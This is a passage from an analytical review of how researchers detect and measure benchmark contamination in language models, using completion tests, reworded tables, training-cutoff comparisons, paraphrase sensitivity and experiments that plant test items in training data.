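where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. For 77 out of 98, this is less than one in ten million. Silvestri and colleagues treat anything below 1% as significant, so the model would count as contaminated.

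Now suppose the rule that picks common values gets 90 questions right, including 70 of the 96 that the model got right. The model alone is right on 26 and the rule alone on 20. Tossing 46 coins gives 26 or more heads about 23% of the time, so the model's answers, though they easily pass the other comparison, are not good evidence that it knows anything beyond the frequencies.

The results on Adult are much like this example. All six models did significantly better than random guessing in the completion task, but none did significantly better than either frequency rule, even when Silvestri and colleagues hid more columns or let the answers vary. On Titanic, Iris and Credit, some models beat at least one frequency rule.

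The comparison with random guessing also has a smaller flaw, because it uses an actual run of guesses, which can be lucky or unlucky. In the existence task on Adult, Llama-70B's score of 24% on the coded copy counted as significant, while Qwen-7B's 30% on the original did not, presumably because the random guesses on the coded copy had gone badly. Comparing each score with a fixed 20% would avoid this, and a model would then always need about 55 correct answers out of 200 to reach significance.

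### Whether beating random guessing is contamination

In the revised version, a model counts as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the original table. By this standard, all six models in the results are contaminated with Adult and Titanic, all but Mistral-7B with Credit, and all but Mistral-7B and Llama-8B with Iris. No model meets the standard for Mushroom, Diabetes, a table of blood donors, a table of telescope readings or a synthetic table.

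The revised version no longer uses the terms "syntactic" and "semantic" contamination and defines contamination as overlap between the training and test datasets. The rule does not match this definition well, because a model that had only read descriptions of Adult could pass the test without any overlap.

Silvestri and colleagues chose the low threshold because their main concern is whether the benchmark still counts as unseen. They regard success against the frequency rules as stronger evidence. They also note that their test can show contamination but cannot rule it out.

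The threshold is flawed because world knowledge can also raise a model's score above random guessing, as the question about the man from India shows. The frequency rules do not remove this advantage because they ignore the relationships between columns. On Titanic, for example, a model could beat them by knowing that first-class tickets cost more.

The synthetic table doesn't rule out world knowledge as an explanation either. Silvestri and colleagues generated it with a program, and no model scored above chance on it. This shows that the procedure does not flag every table, but the table's columns have no real-world meaning, so world knowledge could not have helped. The negative result for Mushroom has a similar weakness, because the usual file gives most of its values as single letters, such as "x" for a convex cap. A fairer control would be a table published after the models' training cutoffs,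 with ordinary, readable columns. If models also scored above chance on that table, above-chance scores on Adult would not be evidence of contamination.

Larger models also showed stronger signs of contamination. Silvestri and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting prior exposure, so benchmarks could overstate their advantage. But larger models know more about jobs, incomes and ticket prices, and that knowledge would produce the same trend.

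They acknowledge that they do not measure how much contamination inflates scores. Because their questions never hide the target, a model could do well on them and still be poor at predicting who earns more than $50,000.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, use a stricter test that does involve the target. They remove all examples of one class from the prompt, such as one of the three species in Iris, and then ask the model to classify only members of that class. A statistical method that learns only from the prompt cannot give the right answer, because it has never seen the label. All eight such methods they tried scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and largely recovered them for two other datasets, on wine and bank customers.

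A language model might still get some of these right by reasoning. The labels are whole numbers, so a model that saw only classes 0 and 1 could guess that unfamiliar flowers belong to class 2. Such guessing is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have worked about as well on the other tables, where the model recovered the labels less well.

Ordinary knowledge of flowers also helps less here than in the completion task, because it does not include which number stands for which species. The result is therefore better evidence of exposure to Iris than a score above 20% on Silvestri and colleagues' questions. It does not show what kind of exposure occurred, because the model could have memorised the rows with their labels or learned from a tutorial that setosa is class 0 and has short petals.

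## Scores on reworded, renamed and unseen data

Recitation and multiple-choice tests can show that a model has learned something about a benchmark, but not whether this raises its score. To find out, researchers run the benchmark's task twice and compare the scores. They may change a detail that should not matter, such as the last digit of a measurement or the name of a column, or they may use data from before and after the model's training cutoff.

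A drop in score is evidence of contamination only if nothing else explains it, so both methods need a control. This could be making the same alteration to data the model has not seen, or running a simple statistical method on both versions.

### Four versions of the same table

Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way in 2024. They presented each tabular dataset in four formats, each building on the one before. The table shows two measurements of the first flower in Iris.

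| Format | Sepal length | Petal length | What the prompt reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sepal_length = 5.1 | petal_length = 1.4 | The name of the dataset |
| Digits changed | sepal_length = 5.2 | petal_length = 1.3 | The name of the dataset |
| Columns reworded | Length of Sepal (cm) = 5.21 | Length of Petal (cm) = 1.30 | That the task is to classify iris flowers |
| Names removed | X1 = 2.65 | X3 = 4.69 | That the task is to predict one variable from others |

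In the second format, Bordt and colleagues changed every nonzero number by about 1% and replaced names and other unique identifiers with values that do not occur in the dataset. The third format uses different words with the same meaning, such as "Body mass index" for "BMI", and the prompt no longer mentions the dataset. The last format removes the column names, converts categories to numbers, and puts all numbers on a common scale, which also removes the units.

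Bordt and colleagues fitted logistic regression to each version to check that these changes did not make the problem harder. The regression scored 86% on Adult in all four formats and 78% or 79% on Titanic, so the format made little difference to a method that learns only from the rows.

The language models were given twenty solved examples and then predicted the target for new rows. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy. The first five datasets were on the open web before 2021. Bordt and colleagues treat the other four as new to the model.

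| Dataset | Original | Digits changed | Columns reworded | Names removed | Logistic regression, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 63% | 86% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% | 78% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| ACS Income | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% | 80% |
| ICU | 69% | 71% | 71% | 55% | 77% |
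| FICO | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% | 70% |
| ACS Travel | 62% | 62% | 65% | 48% | 64% |

ACS Income is the natural control for Adult. Ding and colleagues designed it to resemble Adult, and Bordt and colleagues built their copy from a 2022 census survey.

The last step, removing the names, lowered GPT-4's score by 16 percentage points on Adult (79 − 63) and by 20 on the control, ACS Income (77 − 57). If contamination with Adult had caused the drop, it should have been larger on Adult, but it was four points smaller. A fall after removing names therefore cannot show contamination by itself.

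On Titanic, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy fell 14 points at the second step, when the columns still had their names and the prompt still mentioned Titanic. The same step did not lower its accuracy on ACS Income, FICO or ACS Travel. Each accuracy has a standard error of one or two points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall.

The control is imperfect because the version of GPT-4 in this experiment had training data up to December 2023, which could have included some of the "new" tables. Neither GPT model could list the columns of ACS Income, which makes this less likely. But Ding and colleagues had described the dataset's design in 2021, so ACS Income is a better control for exposure to copies of the records than for exposure to descriptions of the dataset.

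### What the fall on Titanic measures

GPT-4 beat logistic regression on Titanic by 17 points before the change and by three points afterwards. An accuracy of about 80% is probably close to the best anyone can achieve from a passenger's class, sex, age and fare, and GPT-4 seems to have reached 96% by recalling what happened to individual passengers.

The 14-point fall followed changes to the passengers' names as well as to a few digits. A model could have learned from a history of the sinking whether a named passenger survived, and the changes would disrupt this kind of recall too. However, the recitation tests clearly showed that GPT-4 had memorised the table itself.

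In either case, the information that helped was about individual passengers. A description of the dataset as a whole, such as a statement that most women survived, would have been just as useful after the digits and names changed. The fall in the score is therefore evidence of something close to verbatim contamination, and gives a rough estimate of how much that contamination raised the score.

A stable score, however, does not show that a model has not memorised the data. GPT-3.5 completed 194 of 250 random Titanic rows but lost only three points when the digits and names changed. Its original score of 81% was barely better than logistic regression, so it had memorised the rows but made little use of them. GPT-4 had memorised much of the Diabetes dataset and lost only one point on it.

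Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B, which lost two points and one point on Titanic at the second step. GPT-4 was the only one of the four models with a large fall there. Its scores on the five older datasets were inflated, dropping by about six points on average between the first format and the third, but the Titanic fall accounts for half of that loss.

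### What rewording does to Adult

The pattern was different for Adult. Changing the digits barely affected any of the four models' scores, as expected, since none of the models could recite random rows from the dataset. But rewording the columns and withholding the dataset's name lowered every model's score.

| Model | Adult, digits changed | Adult, columns reworded | ACS Income, digits changed | ACS Income, columns reworded |
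|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 72% | 78% | 77% |

Gemma 2 fell from 82% to 78% on Adult. Logistic regression scored the same before and after.

Semantic contamination should produce this pattern if a model has to recognise a dataset before it can use what it has learned about it. Small changes to the records have no effect, so recognising that they come from Adult seems to matter more than their exact values. For example, a model that no longer recognised Adult might base its income predictions on present-day salaries instead of those of 1994.

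The evidence is weak, though. Scores fell by only two to six points, and each score has a standard error of about one point. The new wording may also have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as an awkward replacement for an abbreviated column name. A cleaner experiment would test the two changes separately, first removing only the dataset's name from the prompt, then renaming only the columns.

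GPT-4 could name the columns of the FICO dataset but did not recite its records. It scored 67% with the original names and 68% with new ones, so recognising the dataset does not seem to have helped. Llama 3.1's score fell from 68% to 63% with the same change. Nobody has established what Llama knew about FICO, so it is hard to tell whether this is the same effect as on Adult.

Rewording lowered GPT-4's score most on the Wine dataset, from 95% to 87%, but the score rose to 90% when the names were removed entirely. The dataset has only 178 rows and the standard errors are two or three points, so noise probably explains part of these changes. If the model had depended on recognising Wine, there would be no reason for its score to rise again.

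### Whether using the names is cheating

Some of the help that models get from column names is legitimate. A doctor who predicts diabetes from a table knows what blood glucose is, and it would be strange to test the doctor with the column headings hidden. GPT-4 scored 78% on ACS Income, which suggests that it can apply its knowledge of work and pay to people whose records it had not seen.

Whether this knowledge should count depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If a bank wants to know how well a model will judge its own customers, removing column names from the test would understate the model's usefulness, because the bank's data will have them too. But if a researcher claims that the model learns patterns from twenty examples better than logistic regression does, only the last format gives a fair comparison, because logistic regression cannot use the meaning of a word like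 "education".

In that format, the language models did badly. GPT-4 scored 63% on Adult, well below the 76% it would have scored by always answering "no", even though the twenty examples contained high and low earners in the right proportions. The 16-point loss therefore reflects more than the value of the names, because without them the model also picked up misleading patterns from the few examples.

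Bordt and colleagues tested this ability separately with artificial data. Each example had *d* random numbers, *x*₁ to *x*_*d*, and a hidden set of weights, *z*₁ to *z*_*d*, determined the label:

*y* = 1 if *x*₁*z*₁ + … + *x*_*d* *z*_*d* ≥ 0, and *y* = 0 otherwise.

With twenty examples and two numeric columns, GPT-4 was about as good as logistic regression, but it fell behind as the number of columns grew. With eight columns, it needed 200 examples to match a method that copies the label of the most similar example, and it was still worse than logistic regression. The Adult dataset has 14 columns, so twenty examples without names would not have been enough for GPT-4 to learn much.

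The results on Spaceship Titanic support the same explanation. Its columns describe an invented accident in space, so their names carry little information about the real world. Removing the names lowered Llama 3.1's score by only 5 points, compared with 18 on ACS Income.

Comparing GPT-4 with logistic regression on both income tables, with the names left in, is a fairer test of whether exposure inflated its score on Adult. GPT-4 was five points behind on Adult (81% against 86%) and two points behind on ACS Income (78% against 80%). If contamination had given it a large advantage on Adult, it should have done better there relative to logistic regression, but it did slightly worse. A small benefit could still be hidden, since the two tables differ in their columns and in the share of people above the threshold. But together with the modest effect of rewording, the comparison suggests that what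 GPT-4 had learned from descriptions of Adult added only a few points to its score.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Time gives a natural control that needs no alteration, because a model cannot have memorised what had not yet happened. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the values of a financial series on 20 consecutive days, named the series and the year, and asked for the next day's value. The versions they used for this test had training data up to 2021. For a series of *T* days, the error is

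*E* = (1/(*T* − 20)) Σ min(|ŷ*ₜ* − *yₜ*| / |*yₜ*|, 0.02),

where *yₜ* is the true value on day *t* and ŷ*ₜ* is the prediction. The cap of 2% stops a few wild guesses from dominating the average. The table shows GPT-4's errors and those of a simple rule that repeats the previous day's value.

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Previous day's value, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |
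| US dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| NASDAQ | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Netflix | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |

In 2022, GPT-4 was worse than the simple rule on all five series, so it had no skill at forecasting them. Its error of 0.07% for the NASDAQ in 2020, a year that included a stock market crash, cannot have come from skill, so the model must have memorized many of the values.

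The results for GPT-3.5 are less clear. Its error on the NASDAQ was 0.65% in 2020 and 1.35% in 2022. Some of this increase could be because 2022 was harder to predict. Bordt and colleagues give the simple rule's error only for 2022, and its error for 2020 would have shown whether this was the case.

A model could not work out the closing value on a particular day from general knowledge, such as the fact that technology shares did well in 2020. It needed the values themselves, but it could have learned them from a table of prices or from thousands of news reports that each mentioned one day's close. The test therefore shows that the model was exposed to individual records, but not in what form.

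*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compared programming problems from Codeforces and Project Euler released before and after the training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The more often a problem appeared on GitHub, the more of its tests the models passed, but only for problems released before the cutoff.

This design addresses the objection that people may copy easy problems more often. If that were the whole explanation, the models should also have done better on popular problems released after the cutoff. However, newer problems have had less time to spread, so their popularity may vary less, which would make a relationship harder to detect. The GitHub pages could contain the problem, a worked solution or a discussion, and the correlation does not show which of these helped.

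Training cutoffs are harder to use to find unseen test data than they once were. Some datasets, like ACS Income, are new editions of older ones, and the gap between a model's cutoff and its release leaves little time to build a test that is both new and good. Researchers have recently gone back to altering existing tasks to test coding agents.

### MaxxBench

MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, alters tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 software engineering tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned, which limits contamination. But model developers can tune later models to a benchmark once it is in use. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring file names in lower case, and updates the tests and reference solutions to match.

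In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model solved the task.

| Model | DeepSWE | MaxxBench | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Qin and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which they define as optimising a model for a benchmark without training on its test items. They reserve "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves. A developer who is benchmaxxing might, for example, train the model on generated tasks similar to the test items, or tune it to how the benchmark grades answers. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because some generated tasks could be so similar to test items that Spiesberger and colleagues would call them semantic duplicates.

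The lower scores would fit either explanation. A model that had memorised the original solutions would also fail when the requirements changed, because it would write a solution to the old task. Running the failed solutions against the original tests might help to distinguish the two explanations. If they passed, that would suggest that the model was still solving the original problem.

The new tasks may simply be harder. Unlike Bordt and colleagues' changed digits, these alterations affect what counts as a correct answer. An extra requirement gives an agent one more way to fail, even if it has never seen the original. The comparison lacks a control like ACS Income or logistic regression. A capable model released before DeepSWE could have served as one, as could a group of programmers who attempted both versions.

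Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 2.5 points further than the other model's, a difference of about two tasks out of 89, which is too small to support a conclusion about either model. Comparing the models might otherwise be more informative than looking at each fall alone, since harder tasks should lower both scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the more suspect of the two because its output had included hidden rules from another benchmark.

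### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can alter a model's answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 13 models, none of them a current frontier model, on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that seemed to have changed the meaning.

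Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one small Qwen model had the same accuracy on the original questions as when it was scored by its most common verdict across all the wordings of each question. Yet the two verdicts differed for 23% of the questions, with as many correct answers gained as lost.

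Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain this pattern, since a model that depended on the original wording would lose correct answers without gaining any. They conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may instead reflect sensitivity to wording.

If a model handles a benchmark's original wording no differently from any other wording, paraphrasing the questions should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, however good the model is. Only an excess of newly wrong answers needs another explanation, and McNemar's test can show whether that excess is larger than chance would produce.

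By this standard, the results for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K need an explanation. All 13 models had lower average accuracy across the rewordings than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Contamination could explain the drop, since the benchmark is well known, but so could faulty paraphrases. People who checked a sample of the paraphrases agreed with the automatic checks on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If rewording had changed the problem in most of the remaining 7.6%, those changes could account for the whole drop.

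Faghih and colleagues then required a second model to approve each paraphrase, which raised agreement with human judgement to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the accuracy of the most common answer rose for 8 of 15 models and fell for 7. This suggests that faulty paraphrases caused much of the original fall. The result is not conclusive, because taking the most common of several answers can itself raise accuracy and hide a small loss.

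Sensitivity to wording does not explain GPT-4's fall on Titanic, which was far larger than any that Faghih and colleagues observed. The same kind of change also had almost no effect on tables that the model had not seen. Sensitivity to wording could, however, account for the falls of two to six points on the reworded version of Adult, which are within the range that paraphrasing alone produced.

Some researchers treat a higher score on altered questions as a sign of contamination. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model relay each of 100 multiple-choice questions to another copy, which answered it. In the clean condition, the first copy relayed the question as fully as it could. In the noisy condition, one or more copies deleted part of the question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant material. Several models sometimes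 did better in the noisy condition. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments of a question together reactivated a memory of the benchmark.

A more ordinary explanation is that several versions of a question can be more helpful than one. Faghih and colleagues found that six of seven models answered more factual questions correctly when they first wrote their own paraphrases. GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. The clean condition used one copy of the question, whereas the noisy condition could use several, so the comparison mixes the effects of noise and repetition. Giving the model several clean copies would have separated them. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

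More generally, if both a fall and a rise in scores after rewording are taken to show contamination, almost any result would count as evidence of it.

### Disguised competitions

Most of the experiments above examine the effect of exposure to test items. *MLE-bench* (2024) is unusual because its developers worried mainly about exposure to descriptions of winning solutions. The benchmark consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which an AI agent builds a machine-learning system and can earn a medal for a good result. Winners often explain their methods in posts on the site, and a model trained on these posts could adopt a winning strategy without copying code or remembering data.

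To test for this, the developers rewrote the description of every competition by hand. They removed the competition's name and all references to Kaggle, cut unnecessary text and kept the information needed for the task. An agent based on GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of the competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

The developers also measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. For a text of *n* tokens, they defined familiarity as

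*F* = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁),

the average probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text on which it has trained. The developers found no correlation between a competition's familiarity and the agent's score on it.

Both results suggest that the descriptions had little effect, but neither test is very sensitive. The agent won medals in only about six of the 75 competitions on average, so it had few to lose. The published margins are 0.6 points for the original descriptions and 1.0 for the disguised ones. If these are standard errors, the experiment could easily have missed a fall of two points, about a quarter of the agent's medals. Familiarity is also a rough measure, because a model gives high probabilities to any predictable text, whether or not that text was in its training data.

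The disguise may not have worked fully either. The developers rewrote the descriptions, but an agent also opens the data files, where distinctive columns could reveal the competition. Even an agent that did not recognise the competition could still apply a general lesson from a winner's post, such as which kind of model works well on medical images. That lesson would also help with new competitions, so it would not make the score misleading in the way a memorised solution would.

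The *MLE-bench* results may not hold for later models, which may well have trained on more of Kaggle. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) checked a newer agent called Malena on 30 of the same competitions. It compared the agent's code with 1,350 published solutions, using both a program that detects copied code and embeddings of the code. The embeddings showed no unusual excess of close matches.

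This is useful evidence against verbatim contamination, but it does little to rule out contamination from winners' posts, because two programs can follow the same strategy while sharing almost no code.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* adds a second argument against memorisation. The agent did better when it could run its code and improve it than when it wrote a complete solution in one attempt. If it had memorised its solutions, it should have done almost as well in one attempt. Again, this is mainly evidence against memorised code, because an agent that had learned the winning strategy from a description would still have to write the program and would benefit from a chance to find its mistakes.

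## Experiments that plant copies and rewordings in training

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, and researchers had to infer what each model had seen. In a planting experiment, researchers control this by adding some test items to a model's training data and leaving comparable items out. They then test the model on both. If they choose the items at random, any difference in accuracy too large to be chance must come from the training.

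### Why the choice should be random

A model may have memorised a sentence because it appeared many times in the training data or because it is simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, point out that these two explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary model. They therefore inserted test items and other material into web text and pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, between 0 and 256, so simple items were no more likely than difficult ones to get many copies. They also removed web pages that already contained the planted texts, because these extra copies would have made the counts wrong.

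Comparing a model's performance on data it trained on with its performance on other data can mislead if one set is harder to predict. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) examined Chronos, a family of time series forecasting models. They confirmed that daily records from one set of American rain gauges were in its training files, and compared them with records from nearby gauges that were not. On average, Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, partly because rainfall there was harder to predict, though the difference could be due to chance.

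Records from after the models' release were a worse control. The pattern of rainfall had changed, which made these records easier for one Chronos model to predict than the older ones, by about twice the gap between the two groups of gauges. Comparing benchmark scores from before and after a training cutoff could similarly mistake a change in difficulty for an effect of contamination.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati planted copies of rainfall records in the data they used to train six models. Five of the models fitted the planted records detectably better after 8 to 80 exposures, and the sixth showed no effect even after 320. Altered copies and blends with other records had less effect, and only one of the four model families showed a clear gain from both types.

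### What fine-tuning leaves out

Pretraining a large model is expensive, so most planting experiments fine-tune an already pretrained one. Fine-tuning changes what share of the training data is test items and how soon after training the model is tested.

The effect of a given number of copies depends on how much other text the model trains on. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised the same planted text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The planted material made up 0.08% of the smaller training set in *Hubble*, whereas it may make up the entire set in a fine-tuning experiment.

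Copies in pretraining data can still raise scores considerably. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model with about 1 billion parameters gained roughly one percentage point from benchmark items that appeared four times in pretraining, and 19 points from items that appeared 144 times. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) found that when the *Hubble* models were heavily contaminated with exact copies, their ordinary scores overstated their accuracy on clean items by an average of 13.1 points.

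Fine-tuning also happens just before the test, so the model has no time to forget. Wei and colleagues inserted texts at different stages of pretraining and found that models could forget those that appeared early and were not repeated.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how later training affects memorised answers. They pretrained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores on MATH stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply at around 100. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

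They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's official training problems, which differ from the test problems. This made the correct test solutions more probable for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but less probable for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were apparently forgetting memorised solutions. An experiment that plants its copies during fine-tuning and tests the model immediately would not reveal this forgetting.

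However, fine-tuning lets researchers start with an already capable model, which is an advantage over small-scale pretraining. Without contamination, the models of Schaeffer and colleagues solved almost no MATH problems, so researchers could learn little from the experiment about how exposure combines with skill. Some real contamination also occurs late in training, as with the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

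### Training on a rephrased test

In an early experiment with rewordings, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*) had a language model rephrase the questions of three benchmarks until an n-gram search no longer matched them to the originals. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama on the rephrased questions and tested the models on the originals. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter versions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

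| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After training on rephrased items | After training on exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

These models are long out of date. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, scored only 67.0% on HumanEval. The experiment showed that removing exact matches from training data does not prevent inflated scores.

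Yang, Chiang and colleagues did not show why the scores rose, because they rephrased the whole test set and left no untrained questions for comparison. The models could have remembered the answers to particular questions or become better at that type of question. The exposure was also extreme, since the models trained on the rephrased MMLU test set 16 times.

The results suggest that shared wording still mattered. The larger Llama 2 scored 89.9% when the researchers rephrased only the MMLU questions, compared with 85.9% when they rephrased the answer options too. The gap was wider for Chinese translations, with 93.7% when only the questions were translated and 80.9% when the options were translated as well. Training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C raised CodeLlama's score only to 48.2%.

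Rephrasing also leaves some of the text intact. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses three for breakfast and four for muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each. The rephrased version changes most of the verbs but keeps the ducks, muffins and price. A model could learn to connect these details with the answer, $18, without learning any arithmetic.

### Training on half of a benchmark

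Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in two, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to check for shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that does not carry over to that benchmark.

The experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for each training item, so Olmo 3 learned from worked answers.

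The researchers made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories based on a diagram of clues, and the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. GPT-4 wrote new stories from the same diagram, or from one with different facts about the innocent suspect. Claude reworded the Python exercises in MBPP and wrote different programs that passed the same tests. The researchers paraphrased ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes.

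The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning. Spiesberger and colleagues give one starting score for each benchmark, so the table repeats it for both halves. "Similar texts" are the training texts whose embeddings are closest to those of the test items, excluding duplicates.

| Benchmark | Training material | Trained half | Untrained half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
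| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MuSR | Similar texts (two sets) | n/a | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| MBPP | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | Similar texts | n/a | 48.8% | 53.1% |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
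| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | All three changes combined | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts | n/a | 22.9% | Not reported |

On MuSR, training on copies and training on semantic duplicates each added about 20 points, and the gain was the same on the trained and untrained halves of the benchmark. The model therefore cannot have relied much on remembering who the murderer was in each story, because that would have helped only with the trained half. It seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery.

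Results with different teachers support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on these mysteries, and Olmo 3 reached 86% to 87% after three rounds of training on its reasoning. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote the reasoning, Olmo 3 reached 81% to 83%. The result depended on how well the teacher reasoned, and it made little difference whether the stories were copies or rewritten versions.

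The planted stories are other examples from the same benchmark as the mysteries in the untrained half, not copies or rewordings of them. Chai and colleagues would call this domain-level contamination, but the extra 20 points are a real improvement if the score is meant to measure how well a model solves MuSR's mysteries. They are misleading only if people read the score as a measure of general reasoning.

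The related benchmark was meant to test whether the skill carried over. For MuSR this was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28.3%, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that TrueDetective may be too hard to detect a real improvement in reasoning. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so an unchanged score there is weak evidence about whether the model got better at logic puzzles.

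The comparison with similar texts is also weaker evidence than it seems for Spiesberger and colleagues' conclusion that a shared topic does not explain the gains. They had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in the training data they searched, so even the closest texts were quite different. A better control would be newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item, with worked answers from the same teacher. If these also raised the score by 20 points, duplication would not be the cause.

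### Different patterns for code and logic puzzles

MBPP provides clearer evidence that copies have an effect of their own. Training on copies of half the benchmark added 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other, as expected if the model had memorised particular solutions. Training on semantic duplicates added nearly the same amount on both halves, 8.7 and 7.2 points.

Semantic duplicates may help more than copies on untrained exercises, but this is less certain because the difference is 4.8 points and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

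Semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, by 11.7 points, more than they added on MBPP itself, so the gain extended beyond the duplicated benchmark. The duplicates may have been good training material for programming in general, because Claude, a stronger model, had written up to five different programs for each exercise, with a comment explaining every line. Olmo 3's original training data also contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP exercise, so its starting score may already have included some of the effect.

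On ZebraLogic, training on copies raised the score by 11.5 points on the trained half and 6.5 points on the untrained half, but semantic duplicates barely helped. Combining all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the altered puzzles and the teacher's reasoning about them differed too much from the test. Olmo 3 had also trained on exact copies of about half of the benchmark before the experiment began, so many of the "untrained" puzzles were already in its training data.

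Accuracy on the trained half of the paraphrased puzzles rose by only 2.3 points, which is surprising because the paraphrases kept every name and value and the solution stayed the same. A model that readily transferred answers from one wording to another should have improved much more. Learning from a semantic duplicate evidently depends on the task. Even if two items meet a definition of duplicates based on whether solving one is enough to solve the other, a model trained on one will not necessarily solve the other.

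### A more realistic dose

Training on nothing but benchmark items exaggerates what happens in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which most of the training data was ordinary. They based the dose on their search of Olmo 3's data, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts for an MBPP exercise were semantic duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004,

or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no duplicates of its mysteries in Olmo 3's data.

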